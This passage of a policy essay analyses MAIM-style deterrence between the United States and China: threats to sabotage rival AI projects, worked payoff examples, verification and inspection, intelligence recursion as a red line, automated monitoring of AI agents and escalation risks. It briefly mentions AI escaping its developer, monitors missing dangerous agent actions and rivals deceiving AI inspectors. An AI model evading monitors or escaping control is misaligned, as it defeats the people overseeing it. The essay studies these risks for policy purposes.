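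Mueller is confident that some level of attack would not bring nuclear retaliation, although the target itself might not know in advance where that level lies. He adds that a promise to retaliate in kind might not protect the leading state, because a country that is losing the race might gladly give up its own modest AI project to destroy a better one. The leader would have to threaten something worse than an equal response, and the attacker might doubt that the leader would follow through.

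Both sides therefore have trouble making their threats believable, and which threat is believed probably depends on the size of the attack. Threats of covert sabotage and limited cyberattacks are believable because the victim would struggle to justify a war over them. A bombing campaign might delay a project much longer, but few leaders would start one against a nuclear power because of a forecast.

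Better security would make this problem worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to keep hackers out, so these milder options could disappear even if no government set out to block them.

A state could try to prove its resolve by starting with small attacks and gradually escalating. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks this might help persuade a rival to take the state seriously (*Refining MAIM*, 2025). Delaney agrees, and says China might need to do this because Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so Washington might assume it was bluffing again. But a successful hack mainly shows that a state is willing to hack. It is much weaker evidence that the state would fire missiles,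 because the risks are so different.

Public commitments can also make a threat believable. Mueller says that leaders can make promises that would damage them politically if broken, or state exactly what they will do and when. However, a rival can also learn from a precise threat how far it can safely go. Leaders also like to keep their options open, and Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out threats in the past decade, which rivals will remember.

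### Why a rival might carry on

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that even a rival certain that it will be attacked if it continues might not stop, because halting would involve "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack" (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja). The rival has a reason to carry on, since it would then lose its project only if the attack worked, whereas stopping would make the loss certain.

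Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He doubts that sabotage could do much more than delay a project. A state that believes it is competing for permanent security, or trying to avoid permanent subjugation, won't give up just to avoid a delay.

A government could believe a threat of sabotage and still carry on with its project. Suppose it values success at 100 and would have to spend an unrecoverable 10 on the project. It expects an attack with a probability of 0.8 and thinks the attack would have a 0.5 chance of ending the project for good. The chance of losing the project is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of success is 0.6. Carrying on is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 and stopping is worth nothing, so the government carries on.

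To change the target's mind, the threatening state would have to add a penalty that hurts whether or not the sabotage works, such as an attack on other assets. The target expects to suffer this penalty 80 per cent of the time, so the penalty must exceed 50 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5. It would then be nearly two thirds as bad as success is good, which is enormous if success means dominating the world. This is why Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to rely on punishment, with a greater danger of uncontrolled escalation.

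If the government had already spent the 10, stopping would no longer save that money, so the penalty would have to rise above 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75. Making a state abandon a half-finished project, which is called compellence, is therefore harder than deterring it from starting one. This is a problem for MAIM because a project tends to look most dangerous when it is nearly complete.

But Rehman and his colleagues overstate their case when they treat stopping and suffering an attack as equally costly, because a government that never starts keeps its money. In the example, if the project cost more than 60, the threat of sabotage would be enough without any added penalty. Sabotage should therefore work best against expensive projects with uncertain rewards. AI may not fit that description well, since a developer can recover much of what it spent by using the same chips to serve paying customers, even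 if it never builds a superintelligence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a mathematical reason why the fear of disaster might not slow a race either. In its model of a nuclear standoff, the gain that would justify a first strike is

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is the initial cost. If π is 0.5 and I is 10, doubling D from 100 to 200 raises the necessary gain from 120 to 220, so worse weapons make both sides more careful. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, D drops out altogether. A country that holds back does nothing to prevent its rival from causing the same disaster, so it may as well go ahead. A threat of sabotage could restore some of the caution, because it attaches a cost to racing that a country can avoid by holding back. The model assumes that the race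 has no equivalent of nuclear retaliation, so it can't tell us how much.

Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises, in which people play the American and Chinese governments during an AI race. The two sides often sabotage each other's projects covertly, which slows both down without stopping either. He had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development in these games, though he admits that the sample is small. The outcomes also depend on how effective the games' designers think sabotage would be, so they are better evidence of what informed people expect than of what would happen.

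Governments are often more cautious than these calculations suggest. In the first example, carrying on was worth 50 on average but had a 40 per cent chance of failing with a large loss. Abecassis accepts that a risk-averse leadership might refuse this gamble, and considers this one of the better arguments for MAIM. But the same leadership might be even more afraid of letting its rival win. A government whose AI companies are private could also decide that leaving them alone was safer, because interfering might lose the country the race.

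### What the rival gets for stopping

The calculation so far assumes that a state that stops is left no worse off than before. But it might face further attacks, or the rival that threatened it might go ahead with its own superintelligence. Mueller cites another political scientist, Reid Pauly, on what Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. Showing that it is very willing to attack may make a state's threats believable but its promises of restraint less so.

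This table extends the example to show how much assurance matters. In each row, the government stops only if the added penalty for continuing is larger than the figure on the right.

| What the target expects if it stops | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| It is left alone, and nobody else dominates | 62.5 |
| It is left alone, but has a 30 per cent chance of losing 100 because the rival dominates | 85 |
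| It still has a 40 per cent chance of suffering the penalty | 125 |
| It is as likely to suffer the penalty as if it had carried on | No penalty is large enough |
| Both sides hold back, and the benefits to the target are worth 30 | 25 |

(The second row allows for the rival also dominating if the target carries on and the sabotage works.)

Assurance can be as effective as a much bigger threat. Going from the third row to the first halves the necessary penalty, and mutual restraint reduces it to a fifth. In the fourth row, the state will suffer the same punishment whether or not it complies, so no threat from its rival gives it a reason to comply.

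For restraint to be mutual, the state making the threats would have to limit its own AI projects too. *Against racing to AGI* points out that each side in a race wants to slow its opponent, but mutual deterrence slows both. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack American projects would probably also accept limits on its own in return for an American slowdown. If China attacked American AI projects while racing ahead with its own, Washington would have strong reason to see the attacks as a bid for dominance and to escalate.

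A state may also accept losing the race if it expects to remain safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and explores how self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. One possible outcome is a "safe loss", in which the rival wins but the loser remains safe. A state that thought this outcome likely would have less to fear from stopping and less reason to sabotage the leader. Promises of good behaviour could therefore achieve some of what MAIM relies on threats to achieve.

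Such promises are hard to make believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) analyses the problem as a signalling game. A leading state tries to show that it wouldn't use a decisive strategic advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive conflict. If it does not, the leader gains the advantage and can do as it likes. The rival must decide before it can find out whether the leader was sincere, and an aggressive leader has a strong incentive to send the same reassuring signals as a peaceful one.

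Delaney suggests that the United States could build the promise into its AI, requiring it to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without this rule. That would bind a future American government more tightly than a speech would. But China would have to verify the rule and trust that American engineers couldn't remove it, and Delaney doubts that Washington would accept this constraint.

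Mueller recommends rewards that continue only while both sides keep their promises, since a state that already has its reward may see no reason to keep its word. A joint slowdown could work this way if each side could resume its own project as soon as the other cheated. Continued chip sales could too, but once a rival makes its own chips, the threatening state has to find something else that the rival will keep wanting.

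Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. That might reduce the risk of war, but it would not give either country a reason to stop building superintelligence. If the aim is to stop a project, the promise not to attack has to depend on the project stopping.

### Slowing a project without stopping it

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would leave less for research. If its rivals threatened to sabotage only projects that used the most dangerous methods, such as an intelligence recursion, the state might also choose a safer method.

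Suppose the government from the earlier example has two ways to build its AI, each costing 10. A recursion would be worth 100, and a slower method with more human supervision would be worth 70. Without threats, the government would choose the recursion, which is worth 90 after costs, compared with 60 for the slower method. Now suppose its rival would attack the recursion with a probability of 0.8 and the slower method with a probability of 0.1, and that half of all attacks succeed. After costs, the recursion is then worth 50, as before, and the slower method is worth 0.95 × 70 − 10 = 56.5. The government switches to the slower method, although no threat in the example is strong enough to make it stop.

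This is a more modest and more plausible use of threats than preventing superintelligence. The target government would give up some speed but not its whole project, so it would lose little by complying. The threats work only if the slower method is much less likely to provoke an attack. If the threatening state couldn't tell the two methods apart, or attacked both to be safe, the government would go back to the faster one. The slower method could still lead to a superintelligence that one country controlled, so the threats would delay that outcome without settling which country got there first.

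### One analyst's odds

Delaney has put numbers on the whole argument, assuming that the United States is ahead. He gives a probability for each of three claims:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence (70 per cent). He thinks China will become more aware of what AI can do, but that its establishment may still find talk of total dominance hard to accept.
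2. If so, China attacks and delays American AI development by at least six months (60 per cent). The strategic case seems strong to him, but he thinks leaders and institutions would find it hard to begin. They would find it easier if a war over Taiwan had already started.
3. If both of these hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). He expects a determined China to be able to do real damage without nuclear weapons, and most Americans to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world.

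Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. Delaney bases the figures on his reading of the arguments for and against MAIM. No similar cases are on record from which to calculate them, and another well-informed analyst might easily halve or double the result.

He treats the three claims as "largely independent", which is doubtful. Multiplying the figures doesn't require independence if he chose each one assuming that the earlier claims were true, and he words them that way. But he also says that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate, so China would tend to attack when the United States was likely to back down.

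The effect could be quite large. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down, and China can partly tell, so it has an 80 per cent chance of attacking if the United States would back down and a 30 per cent chance if it wouldn't. China's overall chance of attacking is still 60 per cent, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. But the chance that China attacks and the United States backs down is now 48 per cent, compared with 36 per cent if the two were independent. With Delaney's 70 per cent for the first claim, the total rises from about 25 to about 34 per cent.

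By Delaney's own figures, the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months is 42 per cent (0.7 × 0.6), not the 25 per cent he gives, because his second claim already includes a delay of that length. The 25 per cent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States then backs down. Neither figure includes the outcome that MAIM's supporters want most, in which the United States expects an attack and decides not to race, so China never has to attack.

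## What would each side have to see and verify?

A state can limit its threats to dangerous AI projects only if it can tell which projects are dangerous. It needs to know where its rival's chips are, what they are doing, and how close the project is to a dangerous capability. Satellite photographs and electricity use are good evidence of where the chips are, but they reveal little about what the chips are doing. To learn more, the state would need spies or inspectors in the rival's data centers. Inspections could prevent many mistakes, but they would also show the inspecting state what to attack, so a country that fears sabotage has good reason to refuse them.

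### What outsiders can see

Satellites can photograph a large data center during construction, and its power supply gives a rough idea of how many chips it can run. For example, a site that draws 300 megawatts can run about 200,000 chips if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling.

The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or do AI research. Training sometimes shows up in a site's power use, because thousands of chips work and pause in step. But the operator can smooth this out with batteries, and an intelligence recursion might not look like a training run. Much of the work would be running many copies of an existing model, as a company does for a popular chatbot.

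Judging how close a project is to a dangerous capability is harder still, because the developers themselves often don't know. Abecassis of MIRI points out that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. They can also improve a model considerably after its main training by training it a little more or giving it better tools. Barnett and Scher warn that if this extra work is enough to produce a dangerous capability, rivals may get very little notice.

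Governments can test a rival's models once it releases them, and many Chinese developers let anyone download theirs. But Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a CNAS report on the dangers of Chinese AI, found that the US Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late. He wants such assessments within 72 hours of a model's release. Some of the delay came after the testers had finished, so officials may have known the results earlier. Even so, officials would find it much harder to assess a model that never left its developer's data center.

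Remler's report recommends judging Chinese AI by what it can do, not by how far it trails American AI, though despite its title it doesn't propose red lines that would trigger sabotage. Judging by capability makes sense for the danger of losing control, since an AI that escapes its developer could do harm even if a rival had a better one. But a bid for dominance depends on the size of the lead, so a state threatening sabotage would have to assess its own AI as well as its rival's.

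### Mistakes in both directions

Jason Ross Arnold considers poor visibility the most serious problem with MAIM. His *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two mistakes a government might make. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and sabotage the service. Or American spies might miss an important new model design, and China might reach superintelligence before anyone tried to stop it.

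Arnold thinks MAIM's supporters rely too much on counting chips and data centers. Better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter just as much, and satellites can't see any of these. His main example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less to build than leading American models, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. But R1 roughly caught up with American models without overtaking them, so it shows that chip counts can mislead, not that a country could secretly reach superintelligence with few chips.

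Progress could also come in bursts that end before spies can report them. Spies would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories that are working on frontier models, some of them at several sites. A government that fears sabotage has an incentive to spread false information that makes its AI look weaker than it is.

Spying could increase tensions, because the target can't easily tell whether a spy is checking for danger or stealing secrets to catch up. Arnold thinks China can currently spy more easily than the United States, since American laboratories are poorly protected and Chinese ones are probably much harder to infiltrate. If so, China can make better-informed threats.

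### How often would an alarm be right?

Even good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose a government assesses its rival's AI projects 1,000 times over several years, and the project is dangerous in 10 of those cases. Its analysts recognise 90 per cent of the dangerous projects but mistake 5 per cent of the harmless ones for dangerous. They will raise 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of their alarms will be right.

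The government could demand stronger evidence or send inspectors to check each alarm. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how these options might change the results.

| How the government decides | Dangerous projects caught, out of 10 | Harmless projects flagged, out of 990 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| It accepts every alarm | 9 | About 50 | 15% |
| It demands stronger evidence | 6 | About 5 | 55% |
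| It checks every alarm with an inspection | 8 | 2 or 3 | 77% |

Requiring stronger evidence removes most false alarms, but the government then misses four dangerous projects out of ten. An inspection results in fewer false alarms and fewer missed projects. This assumes the inspectors are as accurate as the analysts and make different mistakes. If the same deception fooled both, the inspection would add nothing.

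These differences could decide whether an attack is worthwhile. In the earlier example, attacking gave the government an expected loss of 12, from a 10 per cent chance of war and some smaller harms. Suppose a truly dangerous project is certain to lead to domination, which the government scores as a loss of 100, and an attack has a 50 per cent chance of preventing it. If only 15 per cent of alarms are right, attacking after an alarm prevents an expected loss of about 8 (0.5 × 0.15 × 100), so the attack isn't worthwhile. If an inspection has confirmed the alarm, the figure rises to about 38.

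A government's existing suspicions matter as much as its evidence. If 200 of the 1,000 cases were dangerous, the same analysts would raise 180 correct alarms and 40 false ones, so 82 per cent of their alarms would be right. Two governments could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same photographs because one already expected the worst.

### Intelligence recursion as a red line

Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion, in which AI does AI research entirely by itself, as a red line. This would cover the activity they fear most while still allowing chatbots and ordinary AI-assisted research. A recursion would probably also need a great many chips, so rivals would have fewer sites to watch.

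Abecassis argues that a red line has to meet three conditions. A state must be unable to do what its rivals fear without crossing the line, the rivals must be able to detect a crossing, and both sides must understand where the line is. He doubts that a recursion meets these conditions, partly because AI is taking over research gradually. A state could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. It could also keep a few people on the project to approve whatever the AI suggests, and insist that the research is not fully autonomous.

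He also worries that a recursion might be over before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt it. But they also argue that a country could gain an overwhelming lead shortly after automating its research, and this is a large part of their case for fearing a recursion. A faster recursion would give rivals more reason to stop it but less time to act.

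Hendrycks and Khoja think a red line can be imprecise. They agree that "AGI" would be too vague, but they note that laws often use words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. Governments could start with a rough line and clarify it through regular talks.

The legal comparison is not very convincing, because courts can decide what "reasonable" means, but no court has that authority over the United States and China. Vague threats to retaliate for cyberattacks are also easier to enforce, since everyone would notice if the American power grid went down. A government can become cautious when it doesn't know how a rival would respond, but it probably becomes bolder when it isn't sure the rival would notice at all.

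Abecassis would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute, which rivals could monitor far more easily. But the United States and China already have both, so the threat would have to make them give up what they have built, which is much harder than deterring them from building it. A limit on compute would also restrict many harmless uses of AI.

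### Is there a visible threshold?

Anthropic's reports on its own research in 2026 give some idea of what the approach to a recursion looks like. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company uses Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale to measure automation. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads" and completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no human involvement.

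In August, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, but none was at level 5, so Anthropic had not started a recursion as Hendrycks and Khoja define it.

Hendrycks has given "a fleet of thousands of AIs" doing fully automated research as an example of a red line. A rival could not tell from the number of AIs alone whether a company had crossed it. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, but people still supervised them. A rival could have learned that only from inside the company.

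Human supervision can hold back the whole process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that people reviewing Claude's code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a/k)

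Here, a is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and k is how many times faster it does that part. If AI works 20 times as fast as people, the formula gives these results:

| Share of the work that AI takes over | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.9 times |
| 90% | 6.9 times |
| 95% | 10.3 times |
| 100% | 20 times |

The table partly supports using full automation as a red line, since research speeds up most as the last human tasks disappear. But a state that left 5 per cent of the work to people would still get about half the maximum speed without crossing the line. Rivals worried about a tenfold speed-up would have to draw the line earlier, at a point where nothing obvious changes.

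Anthropic's 26 per cent can't be put directly into this formula, because people still spend time supervising the work that Claude leads. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though probably not yet twice as fast.

The index would be hard for a rival to reproduce because Anthropic based it on internal records, including Slack messages. Even with these records, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard way to measure automation and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). A spy whose information was six months old would also have missed almost the entire rise from February to August. A company could define full automation and perhaps measure whether it had reached it, but outsiders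 would struggle to tell.

### Declared sites and training records

States could begin by declaring their large data centers and letting rivals compare the list with satellite photographs. Barnett and Scher mention the Treaty on Open Skies, which let its members fly reconnaissance aircraft over each other's territory, as a precedent for agreed monitoring. Flights would show much the same as satellites, so governments would also need records of how the chips had been used.

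Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes a possible agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a certain size before it began. Laboratories and data center operators would keep records that they could not secretly alter, and a jointly run office would compare the records with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, the office could ask for limited access to the site. The agreement would give each side warning of what the other was doing but would not cap how powerful their AI could become.

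Declaring the sites is the most practical part, and checking the records is harder. Daley describes chips that could use cryptography to prove how an operator had used them without revealing training details. But once a country designs and makes its own chips, its rival would have to trust that hardware. A limit on large training runs could also miss recursive self-improvement that relied on running existing models and training them a little more.

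### Inspectors, human and artificial

Human inspectors could count chips, examine records and question staff. Governments have experience organising such visits from nuclear inspections, though the inspectors would need AI expertise. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to that of employees. This suggests that detailed inspection of an AI laboratory is feasible, but a company that lets in evaluators it trusts might still refuse inspectors sent by the Chinese government.

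The AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest are meant to solve this problem by reporting only a verdict. But both sides would have to trust the inspector. The owner would worry that it might secretly leak information with its verdict, while the threatening state would worry that the owner had tampered with it or shown it false records. A bare verdict is also a weak basis for military action. If the inspector reported a violation and the owner denied it, the threatening state would have no evidence to check or show its allies.

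AI inspectors are probably the least ready of these methods. In August 2025 Arnold objected that MAIM's supporters were relying on verification tools that didn't exist yet. The next month Hendrycks and Khoja called work on verification early but promising. A year later the people Daley addressed were still designing verifiable limits on AI rather than running them.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents shows that part of this verification is possible. According to Mint, an automated system checks every action before the agents carry it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews the agents' work afterwards and sends about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. Software can therefore review AI research on an enormous scale, at least when its owner wants it to work. These figures include only what the monitors flagged,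 not the dangerous actions they missed. A rival might also try to deceive an inspector in its data center.

Threats of sabotage may not be enough to get inspectors in. Hendrycks and colleagues say such threats would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know whether anyone had crossed the line it was threatening to enforce. The state could instead threaten to attack something unrelated to AI unless the rival opened its data centers, but he compares this to blackmail and expects states to resist it. A supplier could offer chips in exchange for access, but only while the rival still needed them.

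### Openness can make an attack easier

Inspectors who can confirm that a data center is harmless will probably also learn how to disable it. They could find out where the cooling controls and backup generators are, and which sites a project could not easily replace. Mueller, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that openness about AI development may reduce a rival's suspicions but will also tend to make that rival better at attacking.

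In one respect, MAIM's supporters want this. They think keeping data centers vulnerable makes the standoff more stable, and better information about targets would make threats of sabotage more believable. But the owner has to agree to the inspections, and it has little reason to help a rival plan an attack unless it gets similar access in return. Even then, the exchange might be unequal. If one country had a few giant sites and the other had dozens of small ones, the same information would be much more useful against the first country.

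The owner could lose its secrets as well as its data centers. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the Kreps volume, say that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look almost the same, so inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the AI. AI is also used so widely in a country's economy and armed forces that this access would expose far more than the activity under inspection. By comparison, a visit to a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's conventional forces.

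Vaynman and Volpe's argument doesn't apply perfectly to MAIM. They want to distinguish military AI from civilian AI, but a recursion could be dangerous even if a private company ran it for purely commercial reasons. They also assume that no country will get far ahead and that breakthroughs towards AGI will be fairly visible, both of which MAIM's supporters would dispute. But the problem of exposing secrets remains, and it may be worse for MAIM, because the code that would show whether a project was a recursion could also help a rival start one.

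Vaynman and Volpe suggest deliberately making military AI look different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate networks and distinct hardware. Long-range missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart after the superpowers put the missiles in underground silos and kept launching the rockets from above ground. States could do something similar for MAIM by confining automated AI research to a few marked sites, so that inspectors could leave ordinary data centers alone. However, marking the sites would show rivals where to attack, and a state that wanted to cheat would do its secret research somewhere else.

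Better technology may not remove the dilemma. Daley points out that as AI gets better at detecting violations in records, it also gets better at working out secrets from them. Owners may respond by sharing less, which leaves more uncertainty and gives opponents of an agreement a reason to demand more access. MAIM's supporters worry most about a country that expects its lead to bring lasting dominance, and Daley thinks such a country would have little interest in warning its rivals.

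The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the agreement needed inspections, which both sides knew could provide cover for spying. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. An AI agreement could have a similar gap if both sides declared their largest training runs, which outsiders can partly check, but the agreement did not cover automated research.

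## Could the threat or an attack lead to war?

Sabotaging an AI project could start a war that neither government wanted. The victim might retaliate too hard, mistake a hidden intruder for the first stage of an invasion, or blame its rival for an accident. A government that expected to lose the race might also attack while it still could. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest kind to deter, because the harm they would do is obvious. He worries more about small attacks, which seem low-risk and easy to hide but can grow. MAIM relies mainly on small attacks, so its safety depends on whether they escalate.

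### Retaliation for an attack at home

A missile strike on an American or Chinese data center would probably kill people on the soil of a nuclear power. Destroying a data center in return might not deter a country that was losing the race, so the victim would have a reason to hit something more valuable. The attacker would then have to decide whether to do the same.

The victim might also try to prevent a second attack. Mueller points out that a state can protect its AI projects by destroying its rival's means of attacking them, perhaps before the rival attacks. This could mean bombing missile launchers. Some of China's missiles, such as the DF-26, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an American strike meant to protect data centers could look to Beijing like an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces.

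Cyberattacks are less likely to bring a military response, and Stokes thinks states have partly accepted them. But Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that publicly known cyber operations have mostly had less effect than strategists expected, mainly because human experts are scarce. He expects AI to relieve that shortage. If he is right, governments have shown restraint toward attacks that did relatively little damage, which is weak evidence of how they would respond to worse ones.

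Some ways of deterring an attack would also make it deadlier. Mueller notes that a state can place likely targets near civilians to make its threat to retaliate more believable. MAIM's supporters want data centers far from cities to save lives, but a remote data center may also look safer to bomb.

### What the United States and China say they would do

The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which Wildeford and Delaney cite against MAIM, explicitly allowed for a nuclear response to a major non-nuclear attack on civilians or infrastructure. In October 2022, the Biden administration replaced it with a review that left out the reference to infrastructure and described deterring nuclear attack as the "fundamental role" of nuclear weapons. The new review still included a role for nuclear weapons in deterring a narrow range of other attacks with very serious consequences.

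A weaker version of the critics' point therefore holds. China could not be certain that a devastating cyberattack would not provoke a nuclear response, though the 2022 wording makes one look very unlikely after the loss of a single data center. Since 2011 the United States has also said that it may answer a serious cyberattack with military force. A president can change these policies, or ignore them in a crisis.

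China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. It has been vaguer about cyberattacks. Its 2015 military strategy said China would not attack unless attacked, but would "surely counterattack" if it was. The strategy did not explain what counts as an attack in cyberspace.

American officials don't entirely trust China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. In its 2024 report on China's armed forces, the Pentagon judged that Beijing would probably consider using them if a conventional attack endangered its nuclear forces or had effects comparable to a nuclear strike. Destroying a data center would normally do neither. A long campaign that also hit power plants, communications and missile launchers could come much closer to meeting those conditions.

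### When a covert operation comes to light

An engineer who finds hostile code in a data center's cooling controls can't easily tell what it is for. A spy stealing a model, a saboteur trying to slow a training run and a military unit preparing for war might all begin by breaking into the same network. The victim may have to guess which it has found, and its guess will probably be more pessimistic if relations are already bad.

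A government can discover what it believes are preparations for war and still respond calmly, at least when nobody has caused damage yet. In February 2024, American security agencies said that a group of Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of energy, water and transport companies, apparently so the group could disrupt them in a future crisis. China denied it. The United States removed some of the hackers' access and published warnings, but did not use force.

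Sabotage could be harder to tolerate, because the damage would suggest that the rival had started to act. The victim would also wonder what else it had missed. Fearon suggests in his chapter that such doubt might slightly favour peace, because if neither side trusts its own systems, both should be reluctant to begin a complicated military operation. But he is describing a roughly equal contest, and he accepts that a country much better at hacking than its rival could gain a real advantage, at least for a while.

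A country that feared for its nuclear forces would take precautions, some of them dangerous. Fearon says it could program its missiles to need no contact with headquarters after launch, or smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's territory and leave them there. He mentions these options to show that AI is unlikely to make any country safe from nuclear retaliation. They also show why a stable balance might be unpleasant to live with, since sabotage meant only to spoil a training run could push the other side towards hiding bombs in foreign cities.

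Mueller advises against secret attacks on a serious rival unless the benefits are clear and the attacker is prepared to be discovered. That would rule out much of the routine sabotage that MAIM seems to require.

### Data centers that serve the armed forces too

Armed forces increasingly depend on the same companies that build commercial AI. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed in May to offer their AI technology to the US Defense Department. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the Pentagon wants to give roughly 3 million military and civilian staff access to AI tools, regardless of security clearance. The armed forces may run much of their AI in separate, protected data centers, but an attacker would need good intelligence to be sure which sites it could hit without affecting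 the military.

Suppose China shut down a data center to stop an intelligence recursion, and American commanders lost some of the software they use to sort intelligence or organise supplies. They might reasonably suspect that China was about to invade Taiwan. Mueller points out that during a war over Taiwan, either country might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces. An attack meant only to stop an AI project could therefore look like the start of a much larger war.

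Civilian damage also affects the risk of war. Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf interrupted deliveries and share trading, in addition to whatever they were meant to disrupt. An outage that stopped payments or hospital systems across a large country would make it harder for its government to treat the attack as part of a limited dispute about AI research.

### A weaker power whose chance is closing

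War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational governments should usually be able to find a deal that each prefers to fighting. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon explained why they may still fail. A country that is growing stronger can promise to treat the other fairly later, but it will have little reason to keep that promise once it is stronger. The other country may therefore prefer to fight now. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

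In a simplified example, two countries dispute something worth 1 a year to each of them for 11 years. This year the weaker country would have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war and keeping everything. From next year its rival's AI will cut that chance to 10 per cent. The table compares what the weaker country can expect if its losses from the war are worth 0.5 and if they are worth 20.

| What the weaker country does | War costs 0.5 | War costs 20 |
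|---|---|---|
| Fights this year | 11 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 5 | 11 × 0.5 − 20 = −14.5 |
| Waits, and its rival gives it everything this year | 1 + (10 × 0.1 − 0.5) = 1.5 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

If the weaker country waits, its rival will offer it no more in later years than it could get by fighting then. In the left-hand column, that is only 0.5 for the whole ten years, so even a complete concession this year would not prevent a war. The rival would be willing to promise a larger share of the later years, but the weaker country could not enforce the promise.

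In the right-hand column, which is more like a war between nuclear powers, fighting is disastrous at any time, so the change in military strength doesn't affect the result. The weaker country couldn't gain by going to war even if its chance of winning stayed at 50 per cent, so it loses nothing when that chance falls to 10 per cent.

Fearon makes a similar point without the arithmetic in his chapter on AGI. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win even if it is weaker. A country fighting for its survival can bid very high, so it has less reason to panic about a rival's new technology.

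The danger returns if the weaker country believes AI will let its rival destroy its nuclear weapons or shoot down all its missiles. Fearon thinks this very unlikely. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at almost the same time, using thousands of pieces of equipment it could never test together. He complains that some people assume superintelligence could do anything physics permits. If that were true, he writes, the only rational policy would be to destroy all such research immediately, everywhere. He means this as a criticism of their reasoning, but a frightened government might act on it.

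Leaders' beliefs about AI matter more here than its actual capabilities. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because they thought their position would only get worse. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same if they were about to lose the AI race decisively. He therefore advises the United States not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring, though he admits that AI companies have strong incentives to exaggerate it and a much louder voice than the government.

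The leading country might also attack first. Mueller notes that a state with AGI could use preventive attacks to keep others from catching up. A weaker rival that expected this would have another reason to act early, which would give the leading country more reason to fear the rival.

### Accidents and rogue agents

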